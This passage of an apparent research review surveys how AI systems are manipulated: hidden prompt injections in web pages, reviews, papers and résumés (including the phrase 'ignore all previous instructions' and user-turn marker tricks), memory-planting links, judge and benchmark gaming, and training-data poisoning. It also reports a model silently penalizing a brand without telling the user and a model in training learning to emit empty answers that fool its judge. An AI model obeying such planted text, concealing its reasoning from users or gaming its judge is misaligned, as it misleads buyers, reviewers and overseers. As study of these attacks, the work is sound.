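| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than the older GPT-3.5, although it normally ranked products mainly by name and gave little weight to their pages. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them react to anything that resembles an instruction, wherever it appears. The Perplexity result is notable because the researchers had tuned the text for GPT-4 Turbo, but they gave Perplexity's model links to the pages, so it didn't have to find them.

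*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested live engines that ran their own searches. The researchers published pages about invented cameras and hid an instruction in tiny white text on some of them. Bing Copilot then recommended a camera whose page contained the instruction 2.5 times as often as a similar camera whose page did not. Copilot had always recommended both cameras before the attack, so the attacker gained only by getting the competing camera left out of the answer.

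The instruction also helped fake cameras compete with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended a fake camera 34.0% of the time without the instruction and 59.4% with it, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

An instruction on one page could promote a different page. In a test with invented newspapers, this worked on Copilot at most 25% of the time. In 80% of the successes, the answer never mentioned the page that carried the instruction, so a reader who checked the citations would not have found the instruction.

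These success rates may be lower in ordinary searches, because the researchers' questions told the engines to look on their test website. In a smaller test without that instruction, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Copilot and Perplexity then often left out the laboratory's main website, although it was the top search result. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building more protections.

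### How every seller can end up worse off

Nestaas and colleagues also tested four competing products, varying how many of their pages carried a hidden instruction. A seller did better by adding one, no matter how many rivals already had. But when these attacks became common, the engines recommended every product less often than when nobody attacked.

An example with invented figures shows how planting instructions can help each maker individually but leave all of them worse off. Suppose an engine recommends each of four drills in 90% of its answers. One maker plants an instruction and its drill rises to 100%, while the others fall to 30%. Each of the other makers can raise its drill's rate by doing the same, but once all four have done it, the engine recommends each drill in only 25% of its answers. If one maker then removed its instruction, its drill would fall to 5%, so all four keep theirs.

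All four can lose because an engine can recommend several products or none. When Perplexity ran on Claude 3 Opus, it often refused to recommend anything after finding several attacks. The buyer loses too, since the answer no longer helps them choose.

### How many websites do this

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two databases of internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages and found that about 87% were invisible to visitors. In the crawl alone, roughly eight pages in a million contained one.

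Only 1,521 of the instructions were meant to promote something or improve its reputation, and 541 of those came from one website. Many more were meant to stop AI systems from copying content or to expose automated visitors. The search used 3,963 known phrases, so it would have missed subtler wording and most text in other languages.

Most of these instructions are crude, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. In the summarizing test, closed models such as GPT followed them in 0.6% of trials, while small models given plain text did so in 8%. These rates don't measure how often a promotional instruction would work, because the sample included instructions of every kind and the models weren't choosing between products.

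### Do the instructions still work?

No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 tests on live engines in 2026. Simulations with newer models suggest that the results depend heavily on the model. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents covered a little-known Edifier product, and Paeng added an instruction to one of them.

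| Model | Edifier in the top two, no instruction | Edifier in the top two, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% |

On the newer GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 24% to 82%, but in that test Paeng also made the document three times as long, which may explain part of the increase.

The instruction backfired on the two larger Claude models. Opus still recommended the earbuds 28% of the time when Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of another product, so the instruction seems to have led it to penalize the whole brand. It did not tell the user about the penalty. When Paeng asked it to check each document for planted instructions, Opus found the instruction every time and usually said it would judge the product on its merits, but it recommended the earbuds in only 4%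 of runs.

A drill maker could exploit this by planting a clumsy instruction in a comment on a page about a rival's drill so that the model penalizes the rival, much as companies once bought spam links to lower competitors' Google rankings. Paeng didn't test this on a live system, and the experiment covered only one type of product.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, compared instructions with plain claims on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Sonnet 5. They saved real pages about restaurants, hotels and tours, edited one page, and gave the model the whole set. An automated attacker had up to 20 attempts to get a chosen business ranked first. False claims in the visible text, such as an invented ranking, succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions in the same place succeeded in 2. Instructions had almost no effect on Sonnet 5, which sometimes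 identified them and named the page they came from.

Adding an instruction to a page can also stop the page from reaching the model. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered product listings that had ranked tenth and ran them through a complete search system built on a small open model. When they added a fixed instruction, only 59% of the listings stayed in the top ten, because the extra words made the listings a poorer match for the query. The figure was 88% for text produced by Pfrommer and colleagues' method, and 92% to 95% for reviews and arguments generated by CORE.

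### Shopping agents

Manipulating a shopping agent can have greater consequences because it can place orders as well as recommend products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two browser agents, each running on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a working copy of an online shop. They planted text only where a reviewer or seller could put it, such as in reviews and product details. The text was meant to make the agent buy a particular product, cancel an order, reveal personal information or do something else the user hadn't asked for. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

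Planted text worked best when it promoted a product similar to what the user wanted. The agents bought the promoted product in 71% to 79% of runs when it was in the same category, and in 28% to 31% when it was in another. A review that steers a drill buyer to a different drill is therefore more likely to work than one that promotes a garden hose, and the buyer is less likely to notice. In the same-category runs, the agents strayed from the user's task only 8% to 13% of the time.

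Wang and colleagues expect better agents to be more exposed, because some attacks failed only when the agent got lost before reaching the planted text. When one agent started at the planted text, the attack success rate rose from 71% to 97%. But this prediction assumes that better agents won't also become better at rejecting such text, and the Claude results suggest that some will.

Sellers may be able to sway an agent without giving it instructions. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), claims that premium shirts last longer and that athletes prefer them led an agent to choose a $49.99 shirt when the cheapest cost $13.71. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which prices, ratings, product order and short promotional texts all shifted agents' choices by large and predictable amounts. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, an agent chose a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi in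 10% of runs, but false promotional marks on its photo raised that share to 77%. Adding a low rating cut it to 23%.

### One click that can affect later conversations

Some AI assistants save facts about the user and use them in later conversations, so an instruction that enters this memory could influence many answers. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant such instructions through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites.

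Some company web pages have a button that links to the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A reader who clicks the button on a drill maker's blog gets the summary and has little reason to look at the rest of the prompt. If the reader asks weeks later which drill to buy, the assistant may favor that maker.

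A prompt hidden in a link is harder to block than text on a web page because it arrives as if the user had typed it, so even a model that never followed instructions on web pages would have reason to follow it. In a comparison test by Wang and colleagues, text planted in the user's own message succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs, although the test didn't involve memory.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some of the prompts were meant to save a whole advertisement to memory. Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools, including website plugins and a free software package called CiteMET. Their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

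Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviors that people had reported in its own Copilot. Users can protect themselves by checking where such a link leads and deleting saved memories they don't recognize.

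### How this compares with rewriting a page

Hidden instructions are easier to prohibit than slanted product descriptions. To enforce a ban, a platform only has to check whether a page contains hidden commands to a model, without judging whether the product is good or its description fair. The ban would still need an exception for publishers who use such text to protect their work, since Khodayari and colleagues found more than 4,000 instructions meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material. It would also miss some promotion. Nestaas and colleagues found that greeting the engine by name and praising the product was sometimes enough to sway it, without any command.

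Instructions are often easier to detect, too. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector with an F1 score of 97.3%, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It may do worse on unfamiliar attacks, since none of the existing defenses they tried worked against every type. Simple keyword filters are much less accurate. Only about half of the 31,206 matches from Khodayari and colleagues' search were real instructions to an AI. The rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

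A seller can avoid such detectors by hiding a claim instead of a command. In one of Caville and colleagues' trials, the automated attacker put invented review statistics for a tour company into link titles, which don't appear in the page's main text. On one attempt, Sonnet 5 ranked the company second and wrote that it was "claiming to be" top-rated. Two attempts later, Sonnet 5 ranked it first and presented the invented figures as fact. A scan for hidden text might catch this, but it would miss the same false claim in an ordinary paragraph.

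## How authors, job applicants and AI developers game AI evaluators

An answer engine reads several pages, but an AI evaluator that reviews a paper or screens a job application reads little except what the author or applicant wrote. Authors and applicants can game the evaluator by adding instructions about what to conclude. They can also change stylistic features that tend to earn a better evaluation, such as length or confident framing, without improving the work.

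Most of the evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before a journal or conference decides whether to accept them. Some large machine-learning conferences publish their reviews, and ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects, so researchers can compare AI scores with human ones.

### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post manuscripts before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) identified 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. Their authors had hidden the instructions in white text or microscopic type. Ten papers included a request for a positive review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two both. The other three contained an outline for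 the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses, such as the formatting of figures. Including weaknesses would make the result look more like a real review than pure praise would.

One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using chatbots. Lin doesn't accept this, because a trap only has to reveal that the reviewer used AI. It could ask for a review of a different paper, but the prompts he found all asked for something that helped the author. Many were also nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other, perhaps without much thought.

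The true number is probably higher than 18, because the search could find only familiar phrases left in the public versions of papers, and an author could easily add a prompt for the reviewers and delete it afterwards. In 2025 Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published journals, but the practice has since turned up outside computer science. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a prompt that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found in a preprint on the site SSRN. The prompt was inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the color of the graph. The version in a biomechanics journal didn't contain the text, but the publisher has retracted the paper.

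A hidden prompt can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. Reviewers do this fairly often, even where the rules forbid it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, by Dudík (2026), reports a survey of reviewers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Of the respondents working under a complete ban on language models, 22.5% said they had used one anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered the survey. Some of those who admitted using a model may have done so only to polish their own sentences, which wouldn't expose it to a prompt in the paper.

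### Do the prompts work?

The prompts that authors have hidden in their papers may have little effect. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added one of these prompts to two papers that ICLR had rejected, and asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The reviews still listed weaknesses, although the prompt had told the model not to. When asked, GPT-4o confirmed that it had read the hidden text.

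They then wrote stronger prompts, which phrased the request as the reviewer's own preference instead of telling the model to ignore its instructions. This way, the request didn't conflict with the task. They also put a marker before the request to imitate the start of a user's message. In a test on 26 rejected papers, using four review requests written by researchers, the average score rose from 7.93 to 9.79, with a similar effect for all four review requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on finding the right marker, though an author who didn't know which model the reviewer used could include several.

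GPT-4o was already a lenient reviewer, giving almost 8 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had rejected. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found the same leniency in several other models. He gave ten models 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 and counted how many received at least a borderline accept. Human reviewers gave such scores 43% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 94% of papers and GPT-5-mini for 54%. When Keuper added a sentence calling the paper really good and asking for high scores, both models' rates rose to 100%. When the sentence called the paper really bad, both fell to 0%. Because Gemini already gave most papers passing scores, its fall to 0% is much better evidence than its rise to 100% that the added sentence controlled its scores.

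Three open models hardly reacted to either sentence. But between 56% and 70% of their reviews contained scores that don't exist on the ICLR form, so the added instruction may have had little effect only because these models were bad at following instructions in general.

A larger test reached a different result for GPT-5-mini. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. They hid an instruction at the top of each paper to ignore all previous instructions and write only a positive review. The table gives the share of papers that rose to 8 or more out of 10, among those the same model had scored below 8 without the prompt:

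| Model | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 92% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 71% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 71% | 63% |

The wording is a more likely reason than the cutoff of 8 why GPT-5-mini resisted here and not in Keuper's test. The cutoff doesn't explain the difference, because only 10% to 20% of the model's scores rose at all. Developers have had years to train models against the notorious phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", while Keuper's sentence was a plain request. His sentence also stood just outside the paper's text, where a reviewer might have put their own note, so his results may overstate what an author can achieve from inside a PDF. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues,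 2025) supports the wording explanation. In its test on 1,441 papers, general commands barely moved GPT-5-mini's ratings, while instructions aimed at particular fields of the review form changed them substantially.

Li, Xiong and colleagues varied the attack on Gemini 3 Flash and also found that wording mattered most, followed by placement. Putting the instruction at the end of the paper raised 87% of low-scoring papers to a score of 8 or more, the highest share for any position. Repeating the instruction didn't reliably help.

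Newer models aren't always harder to manipulate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as a Gemini model released a year earlier, while GPT-5.4 was much harder to manipulate than GPT-4o-mini. Success also varies with the set of papers being reviewed, for unclear reasons. Manipulating GPT-4o-mini worked for 92% of low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 but only 26% from ICLR 2025, although the instruction and rating scale were the same.

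The software that opens a PDF can determine whether hidden text reaches the model. Some tools extract all the stored text, including hidden words, as many do with web pages. Others take an image of each page and recognize the visible letters. When Keuper tested several tools, ChatGPT's website passed on the hidden text and Gemini's website did not. But Collu and colleagues report that prompts could succeed against Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini's website may not offer reliable protection.

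*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* made the instruction harder for people to notice by altering a font so that the stored characters spelled out the instruction but appeared on the page as a copyright notice. A person looking for white text would find nothing, but a tool that works from images of the page should read only the copyright notice.

The reviewer's request may also matter, since hidden prompts didn't change Gemini's answer when Lin explicitly asked it for critical comments. An author who hides a prompt doesn't know which model the reviewer will use, how it will read the file or what the reviewer will ask, and risks a retraction if anyone finds the text.

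### Conference rules and the organizers' own hidden prompts

ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden prompts as collusion. If a prompt produces a positive AI review, the author and the reviewer are both responsible, because the author asked for a good review and the reviewer delivered it. Planting a prompt that has no effect counts as attempted collusion. Collusion and attempted collusion both violate the conference's code of ethics, and the conference can reject the paper.

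Rules for reviewers vary more. ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it, took responsibility for the review and kept the paper confidential. NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs". ICML banned language models completely for some reviewers and let others use them for help with understanding papers and polishing reviews. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals, in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

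To enforce its ban, ICML planted hidden prompts of its own. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how it worked:

1. The organizers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for the two phrases.
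4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was simply reporting it.

The chance of picking any given pair is less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use both phrases by accident. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Many authors at ICML must also serve as reviewers, so the conference could punish offenders by rejecting their own papers. It rejected 497, about 2% of all submissions.

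The flagged reviews were about 1% of the total, far below the share of surveyed reviewers who admitted breaking the ban. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is unsurprising because the trap works only if the reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes much of the model's answer into the review. The trap was also public knowledge for most of the review period.

Whether the ban itself changed anything is less clear. ICML assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random, and Dudík reports almost no difference in scores or final decisions. One possible reason is that the two groups behaved more alike than ICML intended, since many reviewers under the ban used a model and 36.5% of respondents under the other policy reported using one in a way that policy didn't allow.

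NeurIPS 2026 also planted hidden prompts in papers, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist who argued that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that peer review needs. Auer noticed the hidden text in one paper after converting the PDF to a Word document. He assumed that the paper's authors had planted it and at first marked the paper for rejection. The organizers told reviewers who asked about the prompts not to penalize the papers.

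The NeurIPS phrases included "The claims of the paper", which many people might write without help. Another reviewer found the same prompt in all four of her papers. If the phrases didn't vary between papers, a match is weaker evidence than at ICML. NeurIPS hasn't explained how it uses the matches.

These traps show that current models still follow some instructions in the documents they read. In ICML's tests before the deadline, most leading models obeyed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. A request to include a harmless phrase shows little sign of manipulation, which may explain why most models followed it even though GPT-5.4 resisted the instructions in the table above. Developers seem to have trained some models to reject blatant commands, but not to ignore every command in a document.

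### Raising a paper's score by rewriting it

An author can avoid these traps and penalties by leaving out instructions and changing how the paper presents its results. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions, an AI reviewer scored the paper six times with each, and the best version was used to start the next round. Five rounds cost about $1 and took five minutes.

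The researchers rewrote the abstracts of 80 papers that two conferences had rejected, using three methods: rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. With the best of the three rewrites for each paper, about 38% of papers scored significantly higher. Chance can't easily explain this, because three attempts at a test with a 5% error rate would produce false successes for at most 15% of papers. Where the rewriting succeeded, scores on a ten-point scale rose by an average of 1.31 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 on GPT-5.4 Mini. New abstracts written from a summary worked better than exaggerated ones, so an author could benefit without exaggerating.

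The scores for soundness rose too. A better abstract might reasonably improve a paper's score for presentation, but it can't make the experiments more reliable. Some of the gains carried over to models and review instructions that the rewriting hadn't been tuned on, which matters because authors seldom know which model or instructions a reviewer will use.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), Yang, Sha and colleagues allowed edits throughout a paper but prohibited any change to its data, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. Their system had an AI reviewer assess the paper, identified recurring criticisms in the reviews, chose from more than 20 ways to respond, and kept a revision only if the new reviews were better. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. After at most eight rounds, 75.1% of papers had gained at least one point, and the average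 gain was 1.21. Most papers started in the range for rejection, and some ended above the borderline for acceptance.

The edits that worked best changed how the model interpreted the research. Repositioning a paper against earlier work or expanding its discussion helped much more than polishing sentences or reformatting tables. Emphasizing strengths was also more reliable than answering criticisms, which often backfired by drawing attention to the weakness. In other cases, the AI reviewer treated a limitation as fixed once the paper discussed it. For example, if a study tested a drug on only 20 people, adding a paragraph about the risks of small samples may be good scientific practice, but it doesn't make the sample larger.

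Human reviewers also respond to presentation, and clearer papers deserve some credit, but AI reviewers don't seem to be rewarding clarity alone. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that nearly all the models it tested criticized unclear writing less often than people did. In Yang and colleagues' test, the edits that improved clarity most directly were among the least effective.

### Why style outlasts instructions

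With GPT-5.4 Mini as the reviewer, the hidden instruction in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* raised the scores of only 8% to 22% of low-scoring papers, and none to 8 or more. Some of those increases may have been chance. Rewriting the abstract could still raise the model's scores. However, the comparison is biased toward rewriting, because Li, Zhang and colleagues searched through many versions for each paper, while *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* used the same instruction every time. A similar search might find an instruction that works.

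Even so, gaming by style will probably last longer than gaming by commands. A model can learn to ignore commands to the reviewer, which have no legitimate place in a paper, but it needs the abstract and discussion to judge the research. This fits Caville and colleagues' finding that false claims swayed Claude more often than instructions did. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at separating a result from its description.

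### Job applications

Job applicants have tried the same two methods. Lin notes that some hid white-text instructions in their résumés before the practice reached scientific papers. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or 10% of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, put the share of résumés with such tricks at 1%. Hidden text can also be keywords meant for older screening software, so these figures don't show how many applicants were addressing a language model. They also don't measure how often the tricks worked.

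Job applicants may gain an advantage by writing their résumés with the same language model the employer uses to screen them. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models choose between résumés written by people and versions generated by language models. The models tended to choose their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

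By these figures, an employer that shortlists 20 of every 100 accountants with human-written résumés would shortlist 25 to 32 of every 100 who wrote theirs with the employer's AI model. Applicants usually don't know which model an employer uses, but they can guess one of the popular ones. The simulations may not match real hiring, where recruiters usually also look at the shortlisted candidates and many employers combine AI scores with other criteria.

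Models may favor their own writing because they recognize it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at identifying their own text also favored it more. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own text better, the preference grew. Xu and colleagues cut the bias by more than half with simple measures aimed at this recognition.

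Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a truthful résumé may gain this advantage without intending to game anything, while an equally good applicant who writes without help loses a place on the shortlist. A rule against hidden instructions would not prevent this.

### AI judges in model benchmarks

AI developers compare chat models by giving an AI judge two answers to the same question and asking which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested these judges for several biases unrelated to an answer's quality.

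The researchers first tested the effect of position by swapping the order of two similar answers. GPT-4 kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in 24%. Developers can't easily exploit this, because the benchmark's organizers decide the order. The organizers can also have each pair judged in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree.

Length is easier to exploit because the developer controls it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and the Claude model each rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Some judges also seemed to favor their own answers, but the researchers had too little data to be sure.

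GPT-4 did well on padded lists, but length still affected its judgments. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a benchmark with a GPT-4 judge and asked one model to write more briefly or at greater length. The model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. When they estimated what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%, so most of the apparent difference in ability had come from length.

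A model that ignores the questions can still game a benchmark that adjusts for answer length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question. They designed the text to confuse the AI judge about which parts of its input were instructions and which were answers. The null model achieved a win rate of 86.5% on the length-controlled benchmark, higher than any genuine model at the time, although anyone who read its answers would notice the trick at once.

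Almost empty answers can also fool some judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that compare an answer with a reference solution to decide whether it is correct. Several of them often accepted an answer that consisted only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed the problem when a model they were training with such a judge stopped solving problems and produced only short openings like these. Nobody had told the model to do this, but the training rewarded any answer the judge accepted, and these openings were easier to produce than solutions.

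These experiments used judges from 2023 to 2025, and newer judges may reject answers that are empty or the same for every prompt. Developers also have less reason to use such blatant tricks than to make a model's answers longer or more appealing, changes that users might not object to.

### Testing many models and publishing one score

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which model's result to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people, not AI judges, vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish the result of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

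Testing several versions of a model and keeping only the best score can inflate that score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose each score is typically off by 10 points because of the particular voters and questions the model happened to get. The highest score among 27 identical models will then be about 20 points above their true level on average. A company that tests only one model doesn't get this advantage. The study also found that large companies received much more of the Arena's voting data, which they could use to train models to suit its voters.

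LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed several of the study's figures and its simulation of the advantage. It said that its policy on testing before release was public, and that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. It also argued that choosing the best of several versions isn't unfair if that version really is better.

Both sides have a point, because private testing can select for luck or for quality. A lucky version's score will fall back as new votes come in after release, while a version that voters really prefer will keep its advantage, though it may be better only at pleasing the Arena's voters. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

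In April 2025 Meta advertised the high LMArena rank of an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public later ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and published examples of the votes. The experimental version often won these votes with long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The voters were people, so replacing AI judges with human ones wouldn't by itself stop developers from using style to game the rankings.

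## Planting text in training data

Text can also influence a model that never searches for it. Developers train models largely on web text, so an article that a drill maker publishes today may affect which drill a later model recommends from memory. This route is slow because the article has no effect until a developer collects it, trains a model on it and releases the model. But the article doesn't have to rank in search results, and deleting it after collection doesn't remove it from the model. Researchers call deliberate attempts of this kind data poisoning.

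### What survives collection and filtering

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a finished training set. They scanned 181,857 archived pages, replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies without posting anything online, and ran the copies through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

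| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The product of these shares is 0.13%. To get 250 pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have comments. That is too many to do by hand, but spam software could do it. The real rate could be lower because some sites block automated comments, and it could differ for companies that use other filters.

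Deduplication, which removes repeated text, made no difference in this test, probably because each comment was on a different page. It should be a bigger obstacle for a network that posts the same article on many sites. But some developers remove duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online can enter the data again in a later crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million articles from state media in the open FineWeb training sets. Removing duplicates across all the crawls would have left 58 million.

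The mix of training data also depends on which publishers block crawlers. Among state-media pages in the English data, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the most recent jump to independent broadcasters opting out. They applied the outlets' 2025 labels to every year, but 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. State media, both government-controlled and independent, made up 0.19% of all English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of Uyghur pages.

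Ordinary quality filters don't check whether a page is propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, partly because of the Pravda network. They knew of no other developers who had done this before.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian news sites that began publishing in April 2022. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no original reporting. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably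 writing for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

A small audience is weak evidence of this intention, since copying and translating articles by machine costs so little that the network might do it anyway. Other Russian operations have stated the aim more explicitly. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots, including imitations of Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The agency built at least three of the Wikipedia imitations before the hosting company blocked them.

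Interested parties may also get claims into training data through Wikipedia, because many developers train on it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that some Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites. A citation may bring the claim it supports into the training data, though not the whole Pravda article.

### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published its audit of the network in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, including one that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social media app. For each claim, it wrote one neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.6% of the 450 answers, rebutted it in 48.2% and gave no useful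 answer in the rest. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that made false claims.

Six weeks later, a smaller audit found that chatbots supported false claims far less often. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, and only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

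The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or tried to get misinformation out of the chatbot. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard's report, wrote five about obscure details in Pravda stories, and added three about well-known claims that major media had debunked. The first two groups of questions produced all 34 Pravda citations.

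But the questions can't explain everything. The five NewsGuard questions accounted for 160 answers, so even if all 21 false answers had come from them, the rate would have been only 13%. NewsGuard hasn't published its full set of prompts, so these five may have been milder than the rest. It also tested six other chatbots, and it counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning.

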